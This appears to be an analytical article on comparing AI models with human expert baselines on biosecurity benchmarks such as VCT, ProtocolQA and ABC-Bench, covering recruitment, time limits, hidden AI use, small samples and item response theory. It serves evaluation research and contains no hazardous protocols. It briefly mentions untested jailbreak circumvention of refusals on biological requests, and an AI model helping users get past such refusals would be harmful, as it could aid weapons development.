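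OpenAI has reported two different human baselines for a virology test that it describes in the same words. The 2025 model card gives an average human score of 40% on a set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, while the GPT-5.5 card gives an expert median of 22.1%. A change of format may explain the difference. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared three developers' reports, found both a single-answer and a select-all version of SecureBio's virology test in use. It also found that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted the human score. The GPT-5.5 card doesn't give enough detail to tell whether the format changed or OpenAI kept the single-answer version and changed only the baseline, which would mean that the human score used for comparison fell by almost half on the same test.

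The right statistic depends on what the model might replace. An attacker who would otherwise need to recruit one specialist would probably get a fairly typical one, so the median expert score is a sensible comparison. A consensus score is closer to what a well-staffed weapons programme could achieve. It is too high a threshold for judging whether a model could replace a single adviser, so a developer who reports only the consensus may make a model look safer than it is.

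### One model above and below the experts

The GPT-5.5 system card gives mixed evidence on whether the model outperforms experts. GPT-5.5 exceeds the expert score on OpenAI's virology test but falls short of the 54% consensus expert score on ProtocolQA. SecureBio, which tested the model before release, found that it exceeded every expert score on SecureBio's own knowledge tests.

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of statistic. The virology baseline represents a typical individual, while the ProtocolQA baseline represents a group. A model that scored 44% on ProtocolQA would be ten points below the consensus but two points above the median expert. Krishna and colleagues report that Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite scored 49% on ProtocolQA, which would also put it between the two expert scores if Amazon used the same short-answer format as OpenAI. On VCT it scored 29%, above the experts' 22.1%.

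In 2025, o3 outscored 94% of virologists on VCT, but OpenAI found that it scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA. The statistic cannot explain this difference, because both comparisons are with individuals. The ProtocolQA experts were also less specialised, which should have made them easier to beat. The most likely explanation is that ProtocolQA required o3 to work out the fix and write it down, while the select-all version of VCT gave it statements to judge.

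Small models can show the same split. The 32-billion-parameter Code World Model scored almost the same as experts on VCT, HPCT (31.2% against 31%) and MBCT (32.7% against 33%). But Meta found that it scored below experts on ProtocolQA, this time in multiple-choice form, so having to write the answer cannot be the whole explanation. Finding a flaw in a long procedure may be a different skill from judging short statements about one.

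A developer who ran only one of these tests could reach either conclusion about Code World Model. Reporting several tests together is better, as long as readers don't average the results into a single level of "expertise". A model that is strong in virology and weak at correcting procedures would be useful for some tasks and unreliable for others.

### From outscoring experts to dangerous expertise

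People often move quickly from "the model beats experts" to "the model holds dangerous expertise". Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The model outscored the experts.
2. The people it outscored were real experts in the subject of the questions.
3. A higher score shows that the model has the expertise the questions were written to detect.
4. That expertise is dangerous.

When a model's lead over experts is small, the short time limits and the choice of statistic are strong reasons to doubt that it outscored them. Code World Model leads by 1.8 points on VCT, for example, and its own score has a margin of error of about six points. The same objections are weak for the best models. Beam scored 61% on HPCT against 31% for experts, and switching between a mean and a median is unlikely to remove a 30-point lead.

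Another objection is that the people taking the test were not experts in what it asked. A doctorate in biology does not make someone good at every laboratory procedure, and the person who wrote a question would presumably have answered it correctly. However, SecureBio matched its questions to each person's specialism, and the best models still scored much higher. This does not show that the models would outscore someone who has carried out the exact procedure. But an attacker looking for help would be unlikely to find such a person, so a typical specialist is a reasonable comparison.

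The claim that a higher score shows expertise is harder to defend. Judging someone else's statements is easier than diagnosing a problem from scratch, and OpenAI's 2025 results suggest that this difference affects scores. Every model OpenAI tested beat the 80th-percentile expert on the multiple-choice tacit-knowledge test, but none reached that level on TroubleshootingBench, which also tests tacit knowledge but requires written answers. The two tests also used different questions and experts, but the pattern is what we would expect if models were better at recognising answers than at producing them.

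More recent results weaken this objection. World-Class Biology requires written answers to research problems. Beam scored 37.9% on it, and 14% is enough to beat the mean for biologists with doctorates. Three language models marked Beam's answers using guidance written by experts, and they may have been more generous than human markers, but a lead this large is still decent evidence that strong models can produce expert-level answers as well as recognise them. It is not evidence that they can do everything an expert does in a laboratory, such as examining a failed experiment, asking for another measurement or noticing something that nobody thought to write down.

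The last premise, that the expertise is dangerous, has the least support from these tests. MBCT covers routine laboratory work, and SecureBio kept the most hazardous material out of VCT. HPCT is arguably closer to the threat, because it covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons, and all 13 models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* beat the expert score on it. But HPCT asks about laboratory methods that legitimate researchers use with those pathogens. It does not test whether a model could guide someone through making a weapon.

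Developers do not treat a score above the experts' as proof of danger. Amazon judged Nova 2.0 Lite to be below its risk threshold for biological weapons, although the model outscored experts on VCT. Reflection rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", although Beam beat the expert score on all four knowledge tests the company ran. Reflection reasoned that other open-weight models were already about as capable. That argument addresses how much Beam adds to what is already available, but leaves open whether its knowledge is dangerous. Both companies also had a commercial interest in releasing their models.

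SecureBio drew a more worrying conclusion from its tests of GPT-5.5, though mainly about experts rather than novices. The model consistently recognised high-risk requests and refused detailed practical help, but SecureBio had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get around those refusals. It was still concerned that the model's scientific reasoning could help experts plan something sophisticated. Even a model that cannot replace an expert may be dangerous in their hands if it fills gaps in their knowledge of biology.

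## How experts are recruited and tested

An expert baseline depends partly on decisions that evaluators make before the test begins. The higher the experts score, the less dangerous a given small model looks by comparison.

| Decision | Raises the expert score, so a small model looks less dangerous | Lowers the expert score, so a small model looks more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Where to find people | Professional networks, authors of relevant papers | Open freelance marketplaces |
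| How to check credentials | Conversations and a sample task | A résumé alone |
| Which questions to assign | Questions from each person's specialism | The same questions for everyone |
| How long to allow | Enough time to finish and check | A tight limit |
| What to pay | A bonus for correct answers | A flat fee |
| Which tools to permit | The web and the person's usual software | Unfamiliar software, or memory alone |
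| How to police AI use | Taking people's word for it | Supervision or screen monitoring |

These are only tendencies, and several can apply at once. Readers often cannot tell which ones did, because evaluators leave out the details. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests that combine images and language. Of the 49 that gave a human baseline, only one stated a time limit.

### Finding experts and matching them to questions

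Evaluators can quickly find people with doctorates on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork, but these sites attract people who have time for short contracts. Senior virologists with busy laboratories are probably not among them. Evaluators may find stronger experts through professional networks, but people recruited on colleagues' recommendations tend to have similar training and similar gaps in their knowledge.

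A résumé can confirm a degree, but it is weak evidence that someone can do a particular task. For *HypER* (2025), a study of AI-generated scientific hypotheses, researchers hired ten medical and scientific experts through Upwork to judge the results. They held several conversations with the experts and gave them sample tasks to confirm they were suitable. Such screening should raise a baseline, but if evaluators admit only people who do well on sample questions, they are partly choosing the expert score in advance.

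Matching experts to questions in their own field is hard. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict the results of recent experiments. About 74% of the people in its expert baseline had doctorates, and the team matched them to questions across 33 subfields. But the published list of participants' fields includes zoology under both optics and quantum physics. Some participants may have had more than one specialism. If they did not, the experts' score of about 20% is too low, and the models' scores of 14% to 26% look more impressive than they should.

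The same study suggests how much a baseline could rise if experts could skip questions. Experts answered about 5% of questions correctly when they thought nobody could predict the result without running the experiment, but about 80% when they thought the result was highly predictable. A real adviser can also decline to answer, but tests usually count that as a failure.

Even when experts are well matched to questions, their scores are not directly comparable with a model's. On HPCT, the test of practical work with human pathogens, experts answered questions chosen for their own fields, while the models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* answered the whole test. A single specialist would probably score below the experts' 31% on the full set. That figure is closer to what a panel would score if each question went to the right member. This makes it a harder standard for a small model, and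 a sensible one if an attacker could choose whom to consult.

### The ABC-Bench baseline

In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how they tested their experts. ABC-Bench consists of practical biology tasks that test-takers complete by writing code. In the fragment design task, they divide a long DNA sequence into shorter pieces that a company can manufacture and a laboratory can join together. In the robot task, they program a laboratory robot to carry out the joining step.

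The team recruited biologists with a doctorate in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent experience in industry. The biologists also needed at least one year of molecular biology lab work and two years of Python experience. The team checked their résumés, allowed them up to five hours per task, and paid them $200 for each task they finished. The biologists could use the internet but not AI.

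| Task | Experts | Mean expert score (0 to 1) | Range of mean scores for eight frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA fragment design | 12 | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Laboratory robot | 9 | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

Several of these conditions probably lowered the expert scores. The experts spent 175 hours on the benchmark's three tasks, or roughly five hours per submission, so the time limit may have cut some of them short. At that pace the fee came to about $40 an hour. Payment depended on "reasonable effort" and did not increase with the score, so experts earned nothing extra by spending the last hour looking for mistakes. Liu and colleagues suspect that early feedback would have led some people to spend less time on background research and more on checking their work.

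The tools may also have held the experts back. A biologist designing DNA fragments normally uses a dedicated design program or works by hand, and rarely writes a script from scratch. On the robot task, the models had a simulator and were told to test their programs in it before submitting them, but the experts' instructions did not mention one.

Other choices helped the experts. The team corrected simple syntax errors, such as wrong indentation, before scoring and excluded two incomplete submissions. If both were from the fragment design task, scoring them as zero would have lowered that task's mean by about 0.05. The experts also used an earlier version of the instructions with more hints about the biology and the method.

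The experts and models had slightly different versions of the fragment design task. The experts had to submit a script that would work on any given DNA sequence, whereas the models submitted finished fragments for a particular sequence. A model could therefore check and repair its fragments before submitting them, even if its script was faulty.

These effects can't be added up exactly, but the baseline is probably too low. Correcting indentation helps the experts much less than unfamiliar methods and a flat fee hurt them. A small model that beat these experts would therefore look more capable than it would against well-motivated experts using their own tools.

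The mean also doesn't show how much the 12 experts' scores varied on fragment design. The published mean, standard error and percentile ranks are all consistent with seven experts scoring zero, four scoring 0.75 and one scoring 1. If those were the scores, the median was zero. Liu and colleagues emphasise that every model outperformed the median expert, but on this task any score above zero would then have been enough.

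Suppose a small model scored 0.40 on fragment design. It would beat both the mean and the median expert, yet under this pattern it would do worse than all five experts who scored above zero. Those five would average 0.80, which is higher than several of the frontier models scored. An evaluator worried about a model replacing a competent specialist should care more about that 0.80 than about the mean of 0.33 for all experts. However, excluding everyone who failed would set the baseline too high, since a person looking for help cannot know in advance which experts will succeed.

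### Tasks that need both biology and programming

A biologist can understand how DNA fragments fit together and still fail ABC-Bench because of a programming error. Liu and colleagues found that some experts ruled out suitable places to divide the sequence, while others had the right idea but implemented it incorrectly. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, models outpaced the experts most consistently in programming.

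When a test requires two skills, an expert can score low without being especially weak in either. If an expert has a 60% chance of getting the biology right and a 55% chance of writing working code, and the two are independent, the expert has a 33% chance of doing both. A reader who took 33% as a measure of biological knowledge would underestimate the expert by almost half. This calculation is only an illustration, because ABC-Bench gives partial credit.

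Results from Zhang and colleagues are some evidence that programming skill matters a great deal. Their programmers, who were new to the biology and could use only the internet, averaged 0.167 on fragment design, compared with 0.33 for the biologists in ABC-Bench. The biologists' 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.59, so the difference does not establish that expertise in biology helped. The two studies may also have scored the task slightly differently.

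The combined score is still relevant to some threats, because a model could supply a skill that a person lacks. It could help a biologist who cannot program to operate a laboratory robot, or a programmer who knows no biology to design fragments. But an attacker could also recruit one person with each skill, and ABC-Bench has no baseline for such a pair. The two could divide the work and check each other's part, so they would probably score much higher than the individuals did.

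Many small models are good at programming, so one that has picked up a standard biological method from its training data could beat most of these experts without knowing more biology than they do. Evaluators could check for this by scoring the biological plan separately from the program, or by letting experts describe their design to a programmer who implements it. They could also let experts use their normal design software, as Liu and colleagues recommend for future baselines.

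### Detecting hidden AI use

If experts secretly consult a language model, the human baseline partly measures that model's performance. This usually raises the baseline and makes a small model look less dangerous. Suppose experts would score 20% on their own and 50% with a model's help. If 8% of them cheated, the average would rise only to about 22%. If 84% cheated, it would rise to about 45%, and a small model that scored 40% would appear to do worse than human experts, even though its score was twice what they would get on their own.

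Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid people in the United States to answer an online survey about drones in the summer of 2025. They flagged 8% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific as likely AI users, and 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. These were ordinary survey-takers earning $1.25 for five minutes, so the rates do not transfer to biologists. But the gap between platforms shows that the choice of platform can matter more than anything else an evaluator does about cheating.

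Asking people whether they used AI is not enough. Nobody recruited on Prolific admitted to it, not even those whom Xu and Malkin had flagged. The most useful evidence came from records of copying and pasting, especially when someone copied a question and then pasted in text from elsewhere. Two people who judged whether AI had written the answers missed 11 participants whom the other methods had caught. Completion times didn't help either, because suspected AI users did not finish faster than the others.

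Trying to prevent AI use can also damage the baseline. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, their estimate of AI use fell sharply, to at least 27.5% of participants, but 29.4% gave irrelevant or nearly empty answers. On a knowledge test, such answers would lower the human score and make the model look more dangerous.

To detect AI use in ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues used Upwork's screenshot feature, compared the experts' submissions with AI-written answers, and asked the experts to declare any AI use. Together these checks are stronger than an honour system, but screenshots do not capture a phone or a second computer. Comparing submissions works best for code and long answers. On a select-all test such as VCT, a correct set of ticks looks the same whether it came from a virologist or a chatbot, and a person using a chatbot has no text to paste into the test.

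Bonuses encourage experts to work carefully, but they also make cheating more profitable. Most people who took the written tests for Zhang and colleagues received hourly pay without bonuses, which gives participants little reason to cheat but also little reason to persevere. Evaluators who can test people in a supervised room can pay for correct answers and still be fairly confident that the answers are the experts' own.

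### How little two experts can show

Even perfect testing conditions cannot make up for having too few people. Suppose two experts take a test and score 55% and 66%. Their mean is 60.5%, the same as the two-expert WMDP biology baseline, although these individual scores are invented. The usual 95% confidence interval for the average score of all such experts is

mean ± *t* × *s*/√*n*

where *n* is the number of people, *s* is the standard deviation of their scores, and *t* is a multiplier that grows as the sample shrinks. Here *s* is 7.8 points, so *s*/√2 is 5.5 points. For two people, *t* is 12.7. The interval is therefore 60.5% ± 70 points, which runs from below zero to above 100% and rules out nothing.

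The multiplier is so large because the two scores provide only one difference from which to estimate how much experts vary. The scores might be close because experts all score about the same, or by coincidence. With the same standard deviation, five experts would give an interval of about ±10 points, and ten about ±6.

Few people would believe that the true average might be 5%, because they have some idea of how experts score on other tests. If earlier studies had shown that scores on similar tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval for two people would shrink to about ±21 points. An evaluator still could not tell whether a small model with a score of 50% was above or below the average expert. The calculation also assumes that the two people are a random sample of experts, and two colleagues from the same laboratory would provide even less information.

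A separate error comes from the limited number of questions. A test includes only some of the questions its makers could have written, and an expert's score depends partly on which ones they chose. For a person who would answer 60.5% of all such questions correctly, this error is about ±10 points on a 100-question test and ±3 points on the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. Adding questions reduces this error but does little to reduce the error from testing only two people. Conversely, testing 50 experts on the same 20 questions would give a good estimate of how experts do on those 20, but not of how they would do on others.

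The choice of experts and the choice of questions can both introduce error, and which error matters depends on the claim. If a developer says only that its model beat the average expert on these exact questions, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. To claim that the model knows more virology than virologists, the developer needs good samples of both virologists and virology questions. When experts answer different subsets of the questions, as they did on HPCT, the differences between their scores reflect both who the experts were and which questions they answered.

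On ABC-Bench, the 95% interval for the mean expert score on the robot task runs from about zero to 0.41. The weakest frontier model scored 0.51, so the sample is large enough to show that these frontier models beat the average expert under these conditions. A small model that scored 0.30 could be above or below that average. The interval does not measure how the same experts would have done on a different robot task or with better tools.

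Published error margins are also easy to misread. Liu and colleagues give a margin after each score, but for models it reflects variation across ten attempts by the same model, while for experts it reflects differences between people. Meta reports the expert score on MBCT, the test of basic laboratory techniques, as 33.0 ± 0.0, which cannot be the real uncertainty for a group of biologists. Meta presumably treated a published number as fixed. Its Code World Model scored almost exactly the same as the experts, so readers need the real uncertainty to judge which did better.

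### What STREAM asks developers to report

McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM reporting standard partly to expose problems like these. It has three criteria for tests with a human baseline, each with a minimum requirement and a higher one for full credit.

| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Number of participants and their qualifications, including experts' fields and training or experience | How evaluators recruited them, and any likely bias |
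| Their scores | A suitable summary statistic | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing that statistic, and differences from the AI's test |
| The conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent, and any problems during testing |

Developers must put this information in their own report on the model, even if someone else tested the people. Otherwise a reader has to find the original paper and work out whether the developer changed anything. If there is no human baseline, the developer must explain why and offer another comparison.

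The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could test two tired graduate students and get full credit by describing the conditions fully. ABC-Bench, two of whose authors also helped write STREAM, would do well on most of the criteria. Its reporting is detailed enough for readers to see the weaknesses of its baseline, which they couldn't do if a company quoted the 0.33 without that detail.

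*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published in spring 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for the virology test. Google compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how good it was. The reviewers then compared Gemini with expert scores from other sources. It beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

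The reviewers acknowledge that even that correction had a flaw. The virology experts had taken the harder select-all version of the test, while Gemini had taken a version with a single right answer. Results for o3 suggest how much this matters. It scored 59% on a single-answer version and 44% on the select-all version, although the questions differed slightly. The experts scored 22% on the select-all version, so o3 leads them by 37 points in the mismatched comparison and by 22 points in the matched one. The same mistake would make a small model look more dangerous than it is.

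Across all of STREAM's criteria, the three reports were patchy. Gemini's met at most five of 19 applicable criteria for any one test, even counting partial credit, while OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for its best-documented test. The reviewers had helped write STREAM. The companies published their reports before it existed, so it would be unfair to accuse them of breaking a commitment. The results are still good evidence that a reader in 2025 could not rely on finding the basic facts about a human baseline.

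### Whether good baselines cost too much

Testing experts properly takes money, time and people with scarce skills. A developer in a hurry to release a small model might reasonably ask whether it is worth doing, especially if the model is much less capable than the leading models.

The fees are modest by the standards of AI development. At $200 per submission, Liu and colleagues would have paid experts about $7,000 for all three tasks in ABC-Bench. McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical baseline in which 15 specialists earn $200 an hour for up to eight hours, which comes to up to $24,000, plus up to $3,000 in bonuses. Sehwag and colleagues spent $336,000 and 7,380 hours of expert time creating and checking the 405 questions in their test, and a team with that kind of budget can probably afford a human baseline too.

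A larger sample is expensive because halving the error takes about four times as many people. Narrowing the interval on fragment design from ±0.26 to about ±0.12 would take 48 experts instead of 12 and raise the fees from $2,400 to $9,600. Finding another 36 biologists who can program would probably be harder than paying them. In a narrow specialism, such as work with a particular family of viruses, there may not be enough willing people at any price.

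Developers can share a baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares 13 models with the same expert score on HPCT, and test makers can measure expert performance once for all developers. But a shared expert score that is ten points too low distorts the comparison for every model, which is a reason to spend more on a baseline that many developers will use.

If the human baseline is too low, a developer may withhold a useful small model or add restrictions it doesn't need. After repeated false alarms, readers could also start to ignore the claim that a model outperforms experts. If the baseline is too high, a developer may release the weights of a model that called for more caution, and it cannot take them back. Flat fees, short time limits and unfamiliar tools can make the baseline too low, while hidden AI use can make it too high.

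Evaluators can still learn from a flawed baseline if they know whether it is probably too low or too high. If the experts had too little time and no reason to check their answers, a small model that scores below them is reassuring, because better conditions would only have widened the gap. A model that scores slightly above them gives little cause for alarm. If AI use may have inflated the baseline, a model that beats it is more impressive than its score suggests, and one that falls short may still be better than any unaided expert.

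Developers can therefore pay for more experts only when results are close. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got a perfect score on the robot task in every run, against an expert mean of 0.20, so testing another 20 biologists under the same conditions would be very unlikely to change which scored higher. For a small open-weight model that scored 0.30, testing another 20 could determine whether its developer reports a score above or below that of the experts.

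## How question difficulty changes the gap between models and people

Recruiting more experts makes the human score more precise, but the gap between that score and a model's also depends on how hard the questions are. A small model can lead a novice by 23 points on one set of questions and by 3 points on another, even though neither's knowledge has changed. Comparing gaps across tests therefore requires separating the difficulty of the questions from the ability of the test-taker. Exam boards face the same problem when students sit different exam papers, and many use a set of statistical methods called item response theory, in which an "item" is a single question.

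### Difficulty and discrimination

The simplest measure of a question's difficulty is the share of test-takers who answer it correctly. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calculates this share across 66 language models for 567 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. The measure depends on who took the test, since nearly every novice may miss a question that 80% of virologists answer correctly.

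Discrimination is how well a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The same paper measures it as the correlation between success on one question and the total score on all the others. One MMLU question had a correlation of 0.84, so models that did well elsewhere were much more likely to get it right. Other questions had correlations near zero or below, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on these. A wrong answer key could cause this, and so could ambiguous wording that confuses only test-takers who know enough to notice it.

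Item response theory gives ability and difficulty separate numbers on a single scale. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly, θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, and b is the question's difficulty. The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. A question's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of answering it correctly. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e.

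Only the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (b) matters, so the zero point is a convention. *AUDITA* (2026), which puts people and AI systems on one scale for questions about audio recordings, sets the average ability to zero. An ability of +1 in one study is comparable to +1 in another only if the studies share some questions or test-takers.

Researchers can't observe θ or b directly, so they estimate them from a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each test-taker and a column for each question. A computer finds the values that fit the table best. This takes many test-takers. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used medical licensing questions, each answered by more than 300 students. In the VCT study by Zhang and colleagues, two novices attempted each question, so the share of correct answers could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Two answers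 are too few to show how hard any single question is for novices.

### One novice, one small model and one expert

Suppose a novice with only internet access has an ability of −1, a small model has 0 and an expert has +1. On a medium question (b = 0), the novice's θ − b is −1, so P = 1/(1 + 2.718), or 27%. The other values in the table come from the same calculation.

| Questions | Novice (θ = −1) | Small model (θ = 0) | Expert (θ = +1) | Model's lead over the novice |
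|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (b = −3) | 88% | 95% | 98% | 7 points |
| Medium (b = 0) | 27% | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| Hard (b = 3) | 2% | 5% | 12% | 3 points |

The model's lead over the novice peaks at about 24 points when question difficulty is halfway between their abilities. The lead shrinks on much easier questions, where both get nearly everything right, and on much harder ones, where both get nearly everything wrong.

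Difficulty also changes how close the model seems to an expert. The model's ability is exactly halfway between the novice's and the expert's, but its score is 71% of the way from the novice's to the expert's on the easy questions and only 29% of the way on the hard ones. Someone who saw only one of these results would think the model was nearly an expert or little better than a novice, depending on which they saw.

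Developers can describe the same lead in several ways, and these don't rise and fall together:

| Comparison of the model with the novice | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | 7 | 23 | 3 |
| Model's accuracy divided by the novice's | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Novice's error rate divided by the model's | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.03 |
| Odds ratio | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

On the hard questions, a developer could truthfully say that the model is more than two and a half times as accurate as a novice, even though the model gets 95% of them wrong. On the easy questions, the ratio of their accuracies is close to 1, but the novice makes two and a half times as many mistakes. That difference could matter a great deal in a long task where any mistake would make the whole task fail.

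The odds ratio stays the same because the model's ability is always one unit above the novice's. This is a good reason to use odds ratios when combining tests of very different difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues did. But gains with the same odds ratio can differ greatly in practice, since going from 27% to 50% probably helps a person more than going from 2% to 5%.

Guessing makes the odds ratio vary with question difficulty. A fuller version of the formula adds a guessing parameter, c, the chance that someone with very low ability still gets the question right. The probability of a correct answer becomes c + (1 − c)P. The US National Center for Education Statistics estimates c for some questions in its national school tests. With c at 25%, as on a four-option test, the model's lead over the novice on easy, medium and hard questions shrinks to 5, 17 and 2 points, and the odds ratios are 2.7,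 2.0 and 1.1. An odds ratio from a four-option test like WMDP is therefore not comparable with one from VCT, even if the same novice and model take both.

The model's lead also depends on how discriminating the question is. Another extension of the formula multiplies the difference θ − b by a number, a, that is larger for more discriminating questions. On a medium question with a = 2, the novice scores 12% and the model 50%, a lead of 38 points. With a = 0.3, the novice scores 43% and the model still scores 50%, so the lead is 7 points.

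A single overall score hides how the gap changes with difficulty. If the easy, medium and hard questions each made up a third of a test, the novice would score 39% and the model 50%. Dropping the easy third would lower these scores to 14% and 27%. The model's lead in points would hardly change, but it would go from about 30% more accurate than the novice to nearly twice as accurate.

### Floors and ceilings

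A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that people of different abilities all score close to the minimum. VCT has one for internet-only novices, who scored close to the guessing level, so a group that knew noticeably less might have done almost as well. This makes VCT a poor test of how much a web browser helps a novice, though it is still good for comparing a model with a virologist.

Ceiling effects are the opposite problem. Once a model scores near 100%, a better model can score only slightly higher. In June 2025, Ho and Berg judged that models had largely saturated WMDP and LAB-Bench, two of the three public tests that developers used most for biological risk, but not the third, VCT. On most public multiple-choice biology tests, models had gone from mostly below the expert score in early 2023 to clearly above it.

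A model can reach the top rank among experts long before it reaches the maximum score. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the median virologist on VCT. In tests by SecureBio, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and then GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist who had taken the test. No later model can rank higher, even though GPT-5.5 scored only 52%.

In the Rasch model, a question gives the most information about someone's ability when its difficulty matches that ability. The information is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer, and it peaks at 0.25 when P is one half. When the difficulty is three logits above or below the person's ability, the information is about 0.045, so it takes between five and six such questions to learn as much as from one well-matched question. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses the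 same idea in an economic model of how tests wear out. In that model, a question is most useful when its difficulty is close to the ability of the leading AI models, and it loses value as its answer leaks into training data.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites research that found signs of ceiling effects in nearly half of 60 widely used AI tests. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 158 tests that appear in the technical reports of 117 models. One of its measures is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the range between the best and worst scores. That share is 91% for Humanity's Last Exam but 62% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

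The most direct evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from RAND. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory to tests of biology that has both beneficial and harmful uses, to learn what the tests show about AI's new capabilities. Many tasks no longer gave useful information, but a group of harder tasks still distinguished between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks.

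Ceiling effects alone could produce much of that pattern. In the earlier example, the same increase in a leading model's ability, from 3 to 4, would raise its score by 23 points on the hard questions, 3 on the medium ones and 0.2 on the easy ones. The RAND result could therefore reflect steady general improvement rather than special progress on dangerous biology. It is still a reason for concern, because models now succeed at tasks that earlier ones failed. How much those tasks matter to an attacker is still a theoretical judgement.

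A question that no longer separates the leading models may still be useful for measuring a small one. A model with an ability of 3 gets 95% of the medium questions right, so those questions barely distinguish it from its rivals. For a small model with an ability of 0, the same questions are the most informative available. Evaluators who retire an old test because frontier models have mastered it may lose the best way to compare a small model with novices.

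When every model gets a question right, evaluators can still examine how each one reached the answer. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* describes an experiment in which an AI judge compared pairs of correct solutions to easy questions, and researchers used its verdicts to predict the models' ability on harder ones. The prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than with scores alone. That comparison favors the judge, because with scores alone the researchers could only assume that every new model was as able as the average earlier one. Judges from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared a few months later. Still, evaluators could try something similar with people by comparing experts' written reasoning with a model's on questions that both answered correctly.

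### Questions selected because people failed them

Test makers often discard questions that untrained people can answer, which builds a gap between models and people into the test before any model takes it.

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a 2023 test, is the best-known case. Its questions were meant to be impossible to answer with a search engine. *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, a critical commentary published by From the New World, says this was checked by giving the questions to skilled, motivated people from other fields, such as doctoral candidates. Experts in the right field scored 65%, or 74% after a conservative allowance for slips. The non-experts scored 34%, and Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* adds that they had web access. GPQA questions have four options, so correcting for blind guessing lowers the experts' 65% to about 53% and the non-experts' 34% to about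 12%.

Some of a gap like this can come from luck. Suppose every novice and a small model have a 40% chance of answering each question in a draft test correctly. The makers give the draft to three novices and keep only the questions that at most one of them gets right. About 65% of the questions survive, and the three novices average 22% on them. Three new novices would still average 40% on the surviving questions, and so would the model. If the makers published 22% as the novice baseline, the model would seem to be 18 points ahead of equally able people.

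The size of this effect on GPQA depends on whether the 34% comes from the same answers used to choose its questions. A simple but expensive fix is to filter the questions with one group of people and measure the baseline with another.

The filter may also widen the gap by keeping questions that are hard for people but not for models, and testing a fresh group does not correct for this. Suppose half the answers on a draft test are easy to find online and half are not. Novices using only the internet get 70% of the first half and 10% of the second, while a model without tools gets 50% of each. The model leads by 10 percentage points on the whole draft, and by 40 after the makers remove the half with easily found answers.

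SecureBio's web-search filter may have widened the gap between models and people on VCT by removing questions that a search can answer. A real project would raise many such questions, so the gap on those that remained doesn't estimate how much more virology the model knows than a novice with a browser. Test makers could give readers a better idea of this by publishing the scores of both models and people on the discarded questions.

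Question selection can also put models at a disadvantage. If test makers discard every question that current models answer correctly, those models' scores fall and people look better by comparison. A small model released later would share some of that disadvantage if it tends to miss the same questions as the earlier models.

A human baseline can easily be reported for questions it was not measured on, and this has probably happened with GPQA. Developers now mostly use a subset called GPQA Diamond, which Artificial Analysis describes as the 198 most challenging questions. Artificial Analysis gives expert and non-expert scores of 65% and 34% for this subset, but From the New World gives the same figures for GPQA as a whole. They probably belong to the full set, since a subset selected for difficulty would be unlikely to produce identical scores. Comparing a model's Diamond score with 65% therefore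 probably means comparing results on different sets of questions.

The error no longer affects whether the leading models outscore experts. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led in September 2026 with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. The gap between first and third is about one and a half of the test's 198 questions, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. But whether a small model that scores 60% falls short of experts depends on what experts score on those 198 questions.

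### Whether people and models find the same questions hard

The worked example assumed that each question is equally difficult for everyone. Under the Rasch model, a test-taker with more ability has a better chance on every question, so an AI model that outperforms a novice on easy questions must also do so on hard ones. If people and AI models find different questions hard, an AI model can lead on easy questions without leading on hard ones, and its lead depends on the kind of question as well as its difficulty.

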